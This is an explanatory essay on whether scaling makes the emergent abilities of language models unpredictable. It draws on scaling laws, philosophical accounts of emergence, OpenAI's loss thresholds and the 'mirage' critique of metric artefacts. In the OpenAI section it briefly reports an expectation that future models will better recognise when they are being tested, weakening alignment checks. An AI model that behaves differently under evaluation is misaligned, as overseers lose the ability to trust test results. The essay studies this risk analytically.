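# Does the scale of AI capability growth make emergent properties unpredictable?

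## What is growing, and what it means for a property to be emergent

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers don't program each ability into a model but test it after training to find out what it can do, and larger models have repeatedly been able to do things that smaller ones could not. Researchers call such abilities emergent, a word with a long history in philosophy and physics, and disagree about whether they can be predicted. This matters for safety because a developer who expects a dangerous ability can prepare for it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives autonomous hacking as an example of an ability that might appear unexpectedly.

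The pessimistic argument, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. AI capability is growing by enormous factors.
2. Systems that grow this much acquire emergent properties.
3. Emergent properties cannot be predicted.
4. So the properties of future AI cannot be predicted.

People who think that scale brings unforeseeable properties accept the argument. The more careful among them amend premise 3 to say that present methods cannot predict emergent properties, whether or not prediction is possible in principle. People who think that abilities grow smoothly reject premise 3 and amend premise 2. They agree that larger models acquire new abilities, but think that these build up gradually and look sudden only because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Critics of premise 1 say that "many times more capable" has no clear meaning. They accept that the computing power behind AI has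 multiplied, but deny that capability can multiply. This view is compatible with either of the others.

For the conclusion to follow, "emergent" must also mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3.

### Compute, training and loss

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put the increase from one model to the next in OpenAI's main GPT series at roughly a hundredfold. GPT-5 broke this pattern that year by using less compute for its first stage of training than its predecessor, so the growth has not been steady.

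That first stage is pretraining. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

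Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred, averaged over the whole text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

Loss falls with scale along a regular curve. Jared Kaplan and colleagues set out early formulas for it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers now call any fitted formula of this sort a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic version:

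L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from data. Because α is small for language models, multiplying compute by a large factor reduces loss only modestly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two things that compute pays for, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Compute is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with one term for each quantity, but their fitting procedure stopped too early and the constants came out wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and obtained a better fit:

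L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can fully predict what people write. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for a finite amount of training. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the penalties are about 0.082 and 0.075, and the loss is 1.97. Multiplying the compute by ten, by raising N and D by a factor of about 3.2 each, reduces the penalties to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss to 1.92. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

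Even for loss, the formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the formula to smaller training runs and applied it to larger ones, with up to fifty times the compute. Its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

The formula's greater limitation, for the argument about emergence, is that it predicts loss, not abilities. It has no term for arithmetic or hacking, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.92 which tasks a model can perform. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 brought transformative abilities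 in mathematics and cybersecurity. These figures come from a fixed sample of company code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities to appear at losses between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

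Abilities can also improve a lot while loss hardly changes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are at nearly the same level on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. The progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering, so even an accurate forecast of loss would not have predicted it.

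Researchers therefore also measure abilities directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%, according to Understanding AI. A capability index is a single score for a model, fitted statistically from its results on many benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

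### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the broadest sense, an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this definition is far too easy to satisfy, remarking in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that file cabinets and decks of cards would have many emergent properties. For instance, a deck has an order, which a single card lacks. Under this definition, premise 2 is trivially true, but premise 3 is false because it is unsurprising that a deck can be shuffled.

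Strong emergence is far more demanding. In Chalmers's definition, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when no one could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the most developed early form of this idea to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that the characteristic properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. If "emergent" means this, premise 3 is true by definition, and the argument depends on premise 2, which now needs evidence that bigger language models acquire abilities not deducible from their workings. No such evidence exists. A computer runs a trained network by fixed arithmetical rules, so a person with the parameters, the input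 and enough time could work out the same answer on paper. CSET also sets strong emergence aside as irrelevant to deep learning.

Weak emergence lies between these extremes. The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) applies the term to a large-scale state of a system that one can derive from the rules governing its parts, its starting point and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means running the rules forward one step at a time. Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of them are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the game. It settles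 down after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau regards the lack of a shortcut as a fact about the system, so even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster than we can. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses critics who reply that "not derivable except by simulation" can only describe the limits of someone's knowledge. Either way, weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, as Bedau accepts, so premise 3 is too strong when applied to them. A practical version of the premise still holds, because simulating a model's training in full means training the model. A developer who has no other way of learning what the model will do therefore finds out too late to forecast it.

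There may be another way, though, and Bedau's paper contains a small example. Simple inspection rarely shows whether a random starting pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a "glider", a five-cell shape that travels across the grid. But someone who runs many random patterns can count how often gliders appear and reliably estimate the probability that another random pattern will produce one. Researchers find scaling laws for loss in a similar way, by fitting a curve to the results of many small models rather than deriving the laws from the rules of training. The comparison is imperfect because the glider statistics apply to more patterns of the same kind, whereas a forecast about a larger model goes beyond the observed range.

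Machine learning has its own definition of emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They adapted this from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who defines emergence as a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, an idea he took from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues compare a large model with a smaller one, whereas philosophers compare a whole with its parts. They measure size mainly by training compute, and they warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can produce it in a smaller model.

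Read literally, this definition requires only that the ability be new. CSET observes that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, though they gained them gradually. Wei and colleagues clearly meant something more. They describe scores that stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. They are right about extrapolating these scores, because extending a flat line produces more flat line. But some other measurement on the same small models might have made the ability predictable.

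Scientists who study complex systems have objected to AI researchers borrowing the word "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a property is emergent when it allows a new and much shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Their model case is fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid by bulk quantities such as pressure and ignores the individual molecules. A jump in a benchmark score is not evidence of such a property, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find any. Krakauer and colleagues think a possible instance is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. Their criticism weakens premise 2 where it relies on physics, because physicists understand the reorganisation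 that turns water to ice, while a sudden rise in test scores may or may not reflect a reorganisation.

### New, abrupt and unpredictable

Much of the disagreement over emergence comes from confusing three claims about a property: that it is new, that it appears abruptly, and that no one could have predicted it. An ability appears abruptly if it goes from near chance to competent over a small change in scale or training. It is predictable if someone could have used information available beforehand to estimate when it would appear. Everyday and scientific examples show that each of the three claims can be true without the others.

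Gas pressure is new without being abrupt or unpredictable. A single molecule has no pressure, but as molecules enter a container a few at a time, pressure builds smoothly to a level that a physicist can calculate in advance. A change can also be abrupt without being new or unpredictable, as when an employee's salary rises by half on 1 January under a contract signed the previous spring. The employee already had a salary, and everybody knew the date. The number of live cells in the R pentomino, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, is unpredictable without being new or abrupt. Nobody can tell how many live cells it will have at step 1,000 without running the game, but it has live cells from the start, and the count changes bit by bit.

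Mixed cases are common too. Krakauer and colleagues mention a computer program that works only once its last component is in place. The sudden jump in performance doesn't surprise the programmers, and Krakauer and colleagues deny that it makes the performance emergent.

The same distinction between abruptness and unpredictability applies to evidence about AI. If a finer scoring method turns a sudden jump into a gentle slope, the ability was not abrupt, but it may still have been impossible to predict the slope before the larger models existed. A jump that survives every change of scoring may still have been predictable from some other quantity measured in smaller models. A developer worried about hacking would have time to react to an unforeseen ability that grows slowly, once tests detect it, and time to prepare for an abrupt one that somebody forecast. The dangerous case is an ability that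 is both abrupt and unforeseen, and showing that an ability is new does not establish either.

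## The view that scale brings properties no one can foresee

People who expect larger models to bring unforeseeable abilities usually start from physics and computer science, where researchers can know every rule governing a system's parts and still fail to foresee what the whole will do. They argue that larger AI models are systems of this kind.

### The argument from complex systems

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) gives the best-known version of this argument. Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, living or not, but denied that a scientist who knows those laws can reconstruct everything else from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

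He began with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The laws of physics favour neither arrangement, and ammonia spends equal time in each on average. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but twice the weight, flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never flips, and every one that a living organism makes spirals the same way. Sugar obeys the same laws as ammonia, yet it has a permanent handedness that those laws lack.

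Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance through some very cold materials. For 30 years, physicists could observe it in the laboratory and knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it before anyone explained it. Predicting superconductivity would have been even harder if nobody had seen it.

A property is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if it can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Ingenuity doesn't help to predict such a property, though it might have helped physicists explain superconductivity sooner. Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation with the right starting pattern. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, so none can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever settle down.

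In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting the outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. By contrast, an astronomer can work out where a planet will be next century without following it through every orbit in between. Wolfram thinks nearly every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is irreducible.

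For his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Stephen Wolfram searched through all the smallest Turing machines, which are idealised computers with only a few rules each. One of them correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 14, but returns 20 when given 15. A slightly larger machine is correct up to 62 but returns 72 for 63. Anyone who tested only the smaller numbers would have concluded that these machines could add. Wolfram believes that trained neural networks contain "lumps of irreducible computation" which happen to fit the training objective, and that nobody can be sure what the networks will do in a new situation. In a 2024 interview with Reason, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he said that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much".

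Wolfram's faulty adding machines show that a program can surprise people when it receives a new input. The argument about scale depends on a different claim, that a larger program will have abilities that a smaller one lacks and nobody could have anticipated.

### The argument applied to language models

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic made this case early, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that language models have a highly predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. They worried that companies can justify spending more on larger models because loss falls so reliably, but can't tell what those models will be able to do. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

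Loss can fall smoothly while an ability jumps because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in a million of the test text, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000005. Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about 0.05, ten thousand times as much, so nobody would notice the change due to arithmetic on the loss curve.

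Arithmetic is also the most striking of the three jumps that Ganguli and colleagues describe. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. These sizes are almost fiftyfold apart, though, so the rise between them may have been gradual. The third jump is in a family of Google models that write computer programs. When the number of parameters doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size. That is a sharp change of pace, although most of the larger model's programs still failed.

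Some abilities remain undiscovered even after training. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developers may not learn that it can do something until somebody asks it to. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found they could get it to discuss any topic.

Researchers who tested these models have said that the results surprised them. In one of 204 tasks described by Quanta Magazine, models had to identify a film from a row of emojis. The simplest model answered "a man who is a man who is a man", while the most complex correctly named *Finding Nemo*. Ethan Dyer of Google Research, who helped organise the test, said that he was surprised despite trying to expect surprises. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, knew of no earlier literature that discussed such abilities. Their testimony is good evidence that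 nobody had forecast these abilities, but weaker evidence that nobody could have, since hardly anyone had tried.

Jacob Steinhardt connected this record to Anderson's argument. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, warned that emergence allows machine-learning systems to change quickly. In the series of posts that followed, *More Is Different for AI*, he argued that increases in scale have repeatedly brought qualitative changes, as they do in physics, biology and economics, and that we should expect more of them. In one of his examples, a small amount of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, expected AI to gain new capabilities that nobody designed or intended, "simply as a result of scaling".

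Steinhardt allows for some prediction. "There will be more qualitative changes" is a forecast, though it doesn't specify the changes, and he thinks people can sometimes fill in the details by reasoning about how a more capable system would behave. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through one such thought experiment and recommends the method for predicting emergent capabilities and their consequences. Someone who accepts premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that emergent properties cannot be predicted, should consider this method a waste of time.

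### OpenAI's thresholds

The best recent evidence for the pessimistic view comes from OpenAI, which builds the models. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". He writes that OpenAI works hard to make testable predictions, but that its large training runs are still experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people running them. Two months later OpenAI published his *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes loss as a shared measure for safety rules and lists the abilities that appeared as the loss of OpenAI's own models fell.

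| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct next token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 (expected) | 50% to 51% | More transformative abilities, so far unknown |

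The middle column converts each loss into a geometric mean probability, as for Chinchilla, and the differences are small. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that Pachocki and his colleagues had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He calls the experience "deeply surreal".

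Pachocki does make some predictions. He thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, possibly as soon as 2027. He expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and the main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He says OpenAI may not be testing for the new abilities today.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, drew a blunter conclusion from OpenAI's chart. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This seems to be true, but no one outside OpenAI could have made that prediction, because the company measured loss on its own private code and kept the results to itself until November 2026. Yudkowsky's remark would still be correct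 if an outsider had forecast the same abilities by date or from some other measurement. Pachocki had the figures, so his admission that the pattern was "not at all clear a priori" carries more weight.

It is also unclear whether the losses in the table are thresholds. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the jump in mathematics but doubts that the lower loss caused it, since much else about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki also compiled his list afterwards. Matching each of a handful of models with the most impressive thing it was the first to do well will produce what looks like a series of thresholds, even if every ability improved gradually. The essay doesn't give the scores for the models in between that are needed to tell the difference. The essay is strong evidence that the people with the best information did not foresee what their models would do, but only weak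 evidence that the abilities arrived abruptly.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Yudkowsky has another argument that does not depend on emergence, which he traces to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play chess as well as it did by making the same moves. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves. The same reasoning applies to a system that is better than people at designing drugs or breaking into computers. If its developers could predict exactly what it would do, they would be as good at the task as it is.

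The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrow. Yudkowsky himself points out that people can often predict the outcome without predicting the moves. A spectator who watched Deep Blue play an amateur could not have predicted its 20th move but would have been sure that it would win. That confidence depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If nobody is sure what an AI system is trying to achieve, its superior ability makes the outcome harder to predict as well.

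The argument is also about what a capable system will do, not which capabilities the next system will have. Someone who couldn't predict a single move by a chess program could still have plotted the ratings of successive programs and estimated when they would pass Kasparov's. So Vinge and Yudkowsky support premise 3 for the detailed actions of very capable systems, but leave open whether anyone can forecast the arrival of an ability.

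### Does irreducibility rule out useful predictions?

Many systems that nobody can predict in detail are easy to predict in aggregate. An office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), a work on forecasting complex systems, the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the air pressure is easy to calculate. Physicists call a description in terms of quantities like pressure coarse-grained, because it discards the details and keeps a few large-scale quantities.

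Bedau also describes a case that involves adaptation, which makes it more like machine learning than a gas is. In a computer model by Norman Packard, simple agents look for food on a grid, reproduce, and pass on their rules of behaviour with occasional mutations. Nobody can work out the history of a population without running the model, but Bedau and his colleagues correctly predicted how one coarse property, the mutation rate, would evolve. They reasoned that a population can't find better rules if the rate is too low, and loses the good rules it has already found if the rate is too high. A rate that was free to evolve should therefore settle between these extremes, and it did. They then scrambled the genes of every agent at once, expecting that a population with nothing worth preserving should benefit from more mutation. The rate rose sharply before falling back.

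In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often this can be done with the simplest cellular automata. Each of these consists of a row of cells, every one either on or off, and a rule that sets a cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible rules, they grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the information about each block, and looked for a new rule that correctly described how the blocks changed.

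They succeeded for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one groups the cells in threes and counts a block as "on" only when all three cells are on, the blocks follow rule 128, under which any region of "on" cells steadily shrinks. An observer who cared only about large solid regions could predict what happens to them with very little effort.

The figure of 240 overstates the case for predictability, however, because in some cases the new rule was about as complicated as the old one and made prediction no easier. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible, and the only simple description Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it was trivial, showing just that a certain five-cell pattern can be present at the start but never appears later. They found no coarse description for 16 rules, including rule 30, and did not know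 whether more computing power would have helped.

Irreducibility therefore proves very little about the coarse properties that people care about. Some irreducible systems obey useful large-scale laws, while for others nobody has found any, so each case has to be examined separately. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram agrees that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility" and says they make science possible, but he doesn't claim that any given question will fall inside one. Even the trivial law for rule 110 has a useful form, since it proves that some pattern never appears, and a developer would like a similar proof for a dangerous behaviour.

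### Emergence as an aid to prediction

Krakauer and colleagues go further by reserving the word "emergent" for properties that allow a shorter description of a system, so emergence in their sense makes prediction easier. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics because the everyday behaviour of steel is emergent in this sense. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain similarly adds to Bedau's definition the requirement that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture them.

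Anderson's own examples fit this picture better than they fit premise 3. New properties were hard to foresee until somebody found the right concepts, and then some became easy to foresee. Anderson says that by the middle of the 19th century scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. Superconductivity took much longer, but understanding it allowed physicists to make new predictions. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier with no voltage across it, and experimenters soon confirmed it. Anderson doubts that Josephson would have discovered the effect without that understanding of superconductivity.

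Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown language models to be emergent in this sense. They consider three kinds of evidence: sharp improvements with scale, abilities the model wasn't trained for, and internal models of the world, such as OthelloGPT's picture of the board. They find all of it suggestive but incomplete. To show that a new ability is emergent, for instance, researchers would have to show that the model wasn't drawing on memorised text, that simpler models lacked the ability, and that it was unexpected given the training data. Even OthelloGPT may have learned many rules of thumb rather than a compact model of the board, as a later study argued.

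This criticism weakens the pessimists' case less than it first appears to. If language models lack emergent properties in the strict sense, forecasters have to work with billions of parameters instead of the few variables such properties would provide. Krakauer and colleagues quote a finding by Anthropic that a faithful account of a model's mechanisms requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" even in fairly simple contexts. They also concede that there is no theory for predicting which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which require a change in their internal organisation. So they reject the pessimists' use of the word "emergent" but accept something close to the careful version of premise 3, that present methods cannot predict the new abilities.

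A pessimist can also question the comparison with gases. Air molecules are nearly interchangeable, and pressure is an average over all of them. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, and an ability such as hacking may depend on a very particular arrangement of them. The quantity most like pressure is loss, an average that researchers can predict, but a low loss is not in itself what people fear. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar distinction between physical systems, in which complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules, and systems that learn, which absorb complexity from their surroundings. This distinction also weakens the pessimist's own examples, because sugar molecules and superconductors are physical systems too. They show that physical systems can surprise us, but not that language models will behave like them.

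The pessimist's best reply is that people learn coarse laws from observation. Bedau writes that in the Game of Life, observation is generally the only way to discover them. Researchers found the scaling laws for loss by measuring loss in many models, but no one can measure an ability that no model has yet shown. To forecast it, someone would have to find a different quantity that changes in smaller models before the ability appears.

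Steinhardt's example of a sudden qualitative change is uranium, and physicists were able to predict that change. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they stacked it layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went, and used the trend to work out in advance which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. They could predict this abrupt change because they had a theory of chain reactions and knew what to measure. Nobody has an equally good theory of what to measure in a small language model to predict when a larger one will be able to hack.

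## The view that abilities grow smoothly and only appear to jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argue that many of the jumps in language models' scores come from how people mark the tests. They accept that larger models can do things that smaller ones can't, but they question whether the change is sharp and unpredictable, the two properties they use to define an emergent ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer became suspicious during a lecture, when he noticed that many of the examples of emergent abilities depended on a few specific ways of scoring.

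In the paper that made emergent abilities famous, Wei and colleagues had already warned that a test accepting only perfect answers may make many small improvements look like one large one. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it.

### How gradual progress can look sudden

The derivation starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as

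loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the chance of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss)

As loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the marker gives a point only if every token is right. If an error in one token makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the model earns the point with probability

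accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of correct tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The model gains three correct tokens between the first row and the second, but its accuracy reaches only 11%. It gains half as many between the second row and the fourth, and accuracy rises by almost 50 percentage points. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2024), in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, compares this kind of scoring to a combination lock, which stays shut until every digit is right.

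The formula alone produces a steep rise in accuracy rather than a sudden jump. Suppose that p starts at 0.5 and that each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss. Accuracy on ten-token answers then rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% over four orders of magnitude. The rise looks abrupt to someone who has tested only the first and fourth models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore list a shortage of large models as another cause of apparent jumps, since few organisations can afford to train many of them.

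They also admit that errors are not independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much this matters on long tasks. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The best of the models that answered without written reasoning was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps it was more likely than not to have gone wrong. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 steps to reach that point. Accuracy fell partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, an effect that disappeared in models trained to reason at length. So p^L explains why the curve bends, but its estimate of the curve's height can be badly wrong.

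### Rescoring the same answers

For their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger.

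They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. The average distance is about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. On this metric, the models improved steadily instead of jumping. As predicted, each extra digit in the answer cut accuracy by a roughly constant factor but added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. Because the answers were identical under both metrics, the models' behaviour can't explain the difference. But four models are very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the largest was about 26 times the size of the next.

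Edit distance is also a crude form of partial credit. If the correct sum is 378 and each digit is one token, 376 and 978 each contain one error and get the same score, although one is wrong by 2 and the other by 600. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda defends partial credit by pointing out that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks.

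### Which metrics show jumps

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that includes the emoji film quiz. If the jumps come from scoring rather than from the models, they should cluster under a few metrics instead of appearing under every reasonable one. For each combination of task, metric and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the overall change in score by the typical change from one model to the next, which gives a high value when there is one large jump among small changes. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

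That percentage would be less impressive if BIG-Bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks anyway. But Schaeffer and colleagues are also cautious about the list because over 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give researchers more than 80,000 combinations to search for a jump, and they would find some by chance.

Wei and colleagues argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they also appear on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick one option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the whole point. If models cross this threshold on many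 questions at about the same size, the total score jumps.

To test this, they used Brier scores to reassess the multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, and the jumps disappeared. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option. Raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.49 now counts as a large improvement, because the score falls from 0.49 to 0.26 and lower is better.

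### Creating a jump on purpose

No one had reported abrupt abilities in AI systems that process images, so in their third test Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by changing only the metric.

The researchers began with small networks that compress photographs and then reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They did something similar with networks that recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, while the chance of getting every character in a group right rose sharply.

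This is the cleanest of the three tests because the researchers created the jumps themselves and knew what caused them. It shows that harsh scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, but not that every jump in language models has the same cause. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), concludes that finer metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

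### Tests too small to detect success

A test with too few questions can also hide progress. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it scores zero on such a test about nine times out of ten. If p rises to 0.6, the model succeeds six times as often but still scores zero more often than not, so both models can appear to lack the ability.

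Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by generating more arithmetic questions, this time without changing the metric. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this further in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by asking a model the same question up to 100,000 times, stopping once it answered correctly. A model that needs 50,000 attempts has an estimated success rate of 1 in 50,000. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which improved steadily with size. On the emoji film quiz, their largest model succeeded 0.26% of the time, which an ordinary test would probably have recorded as zero.

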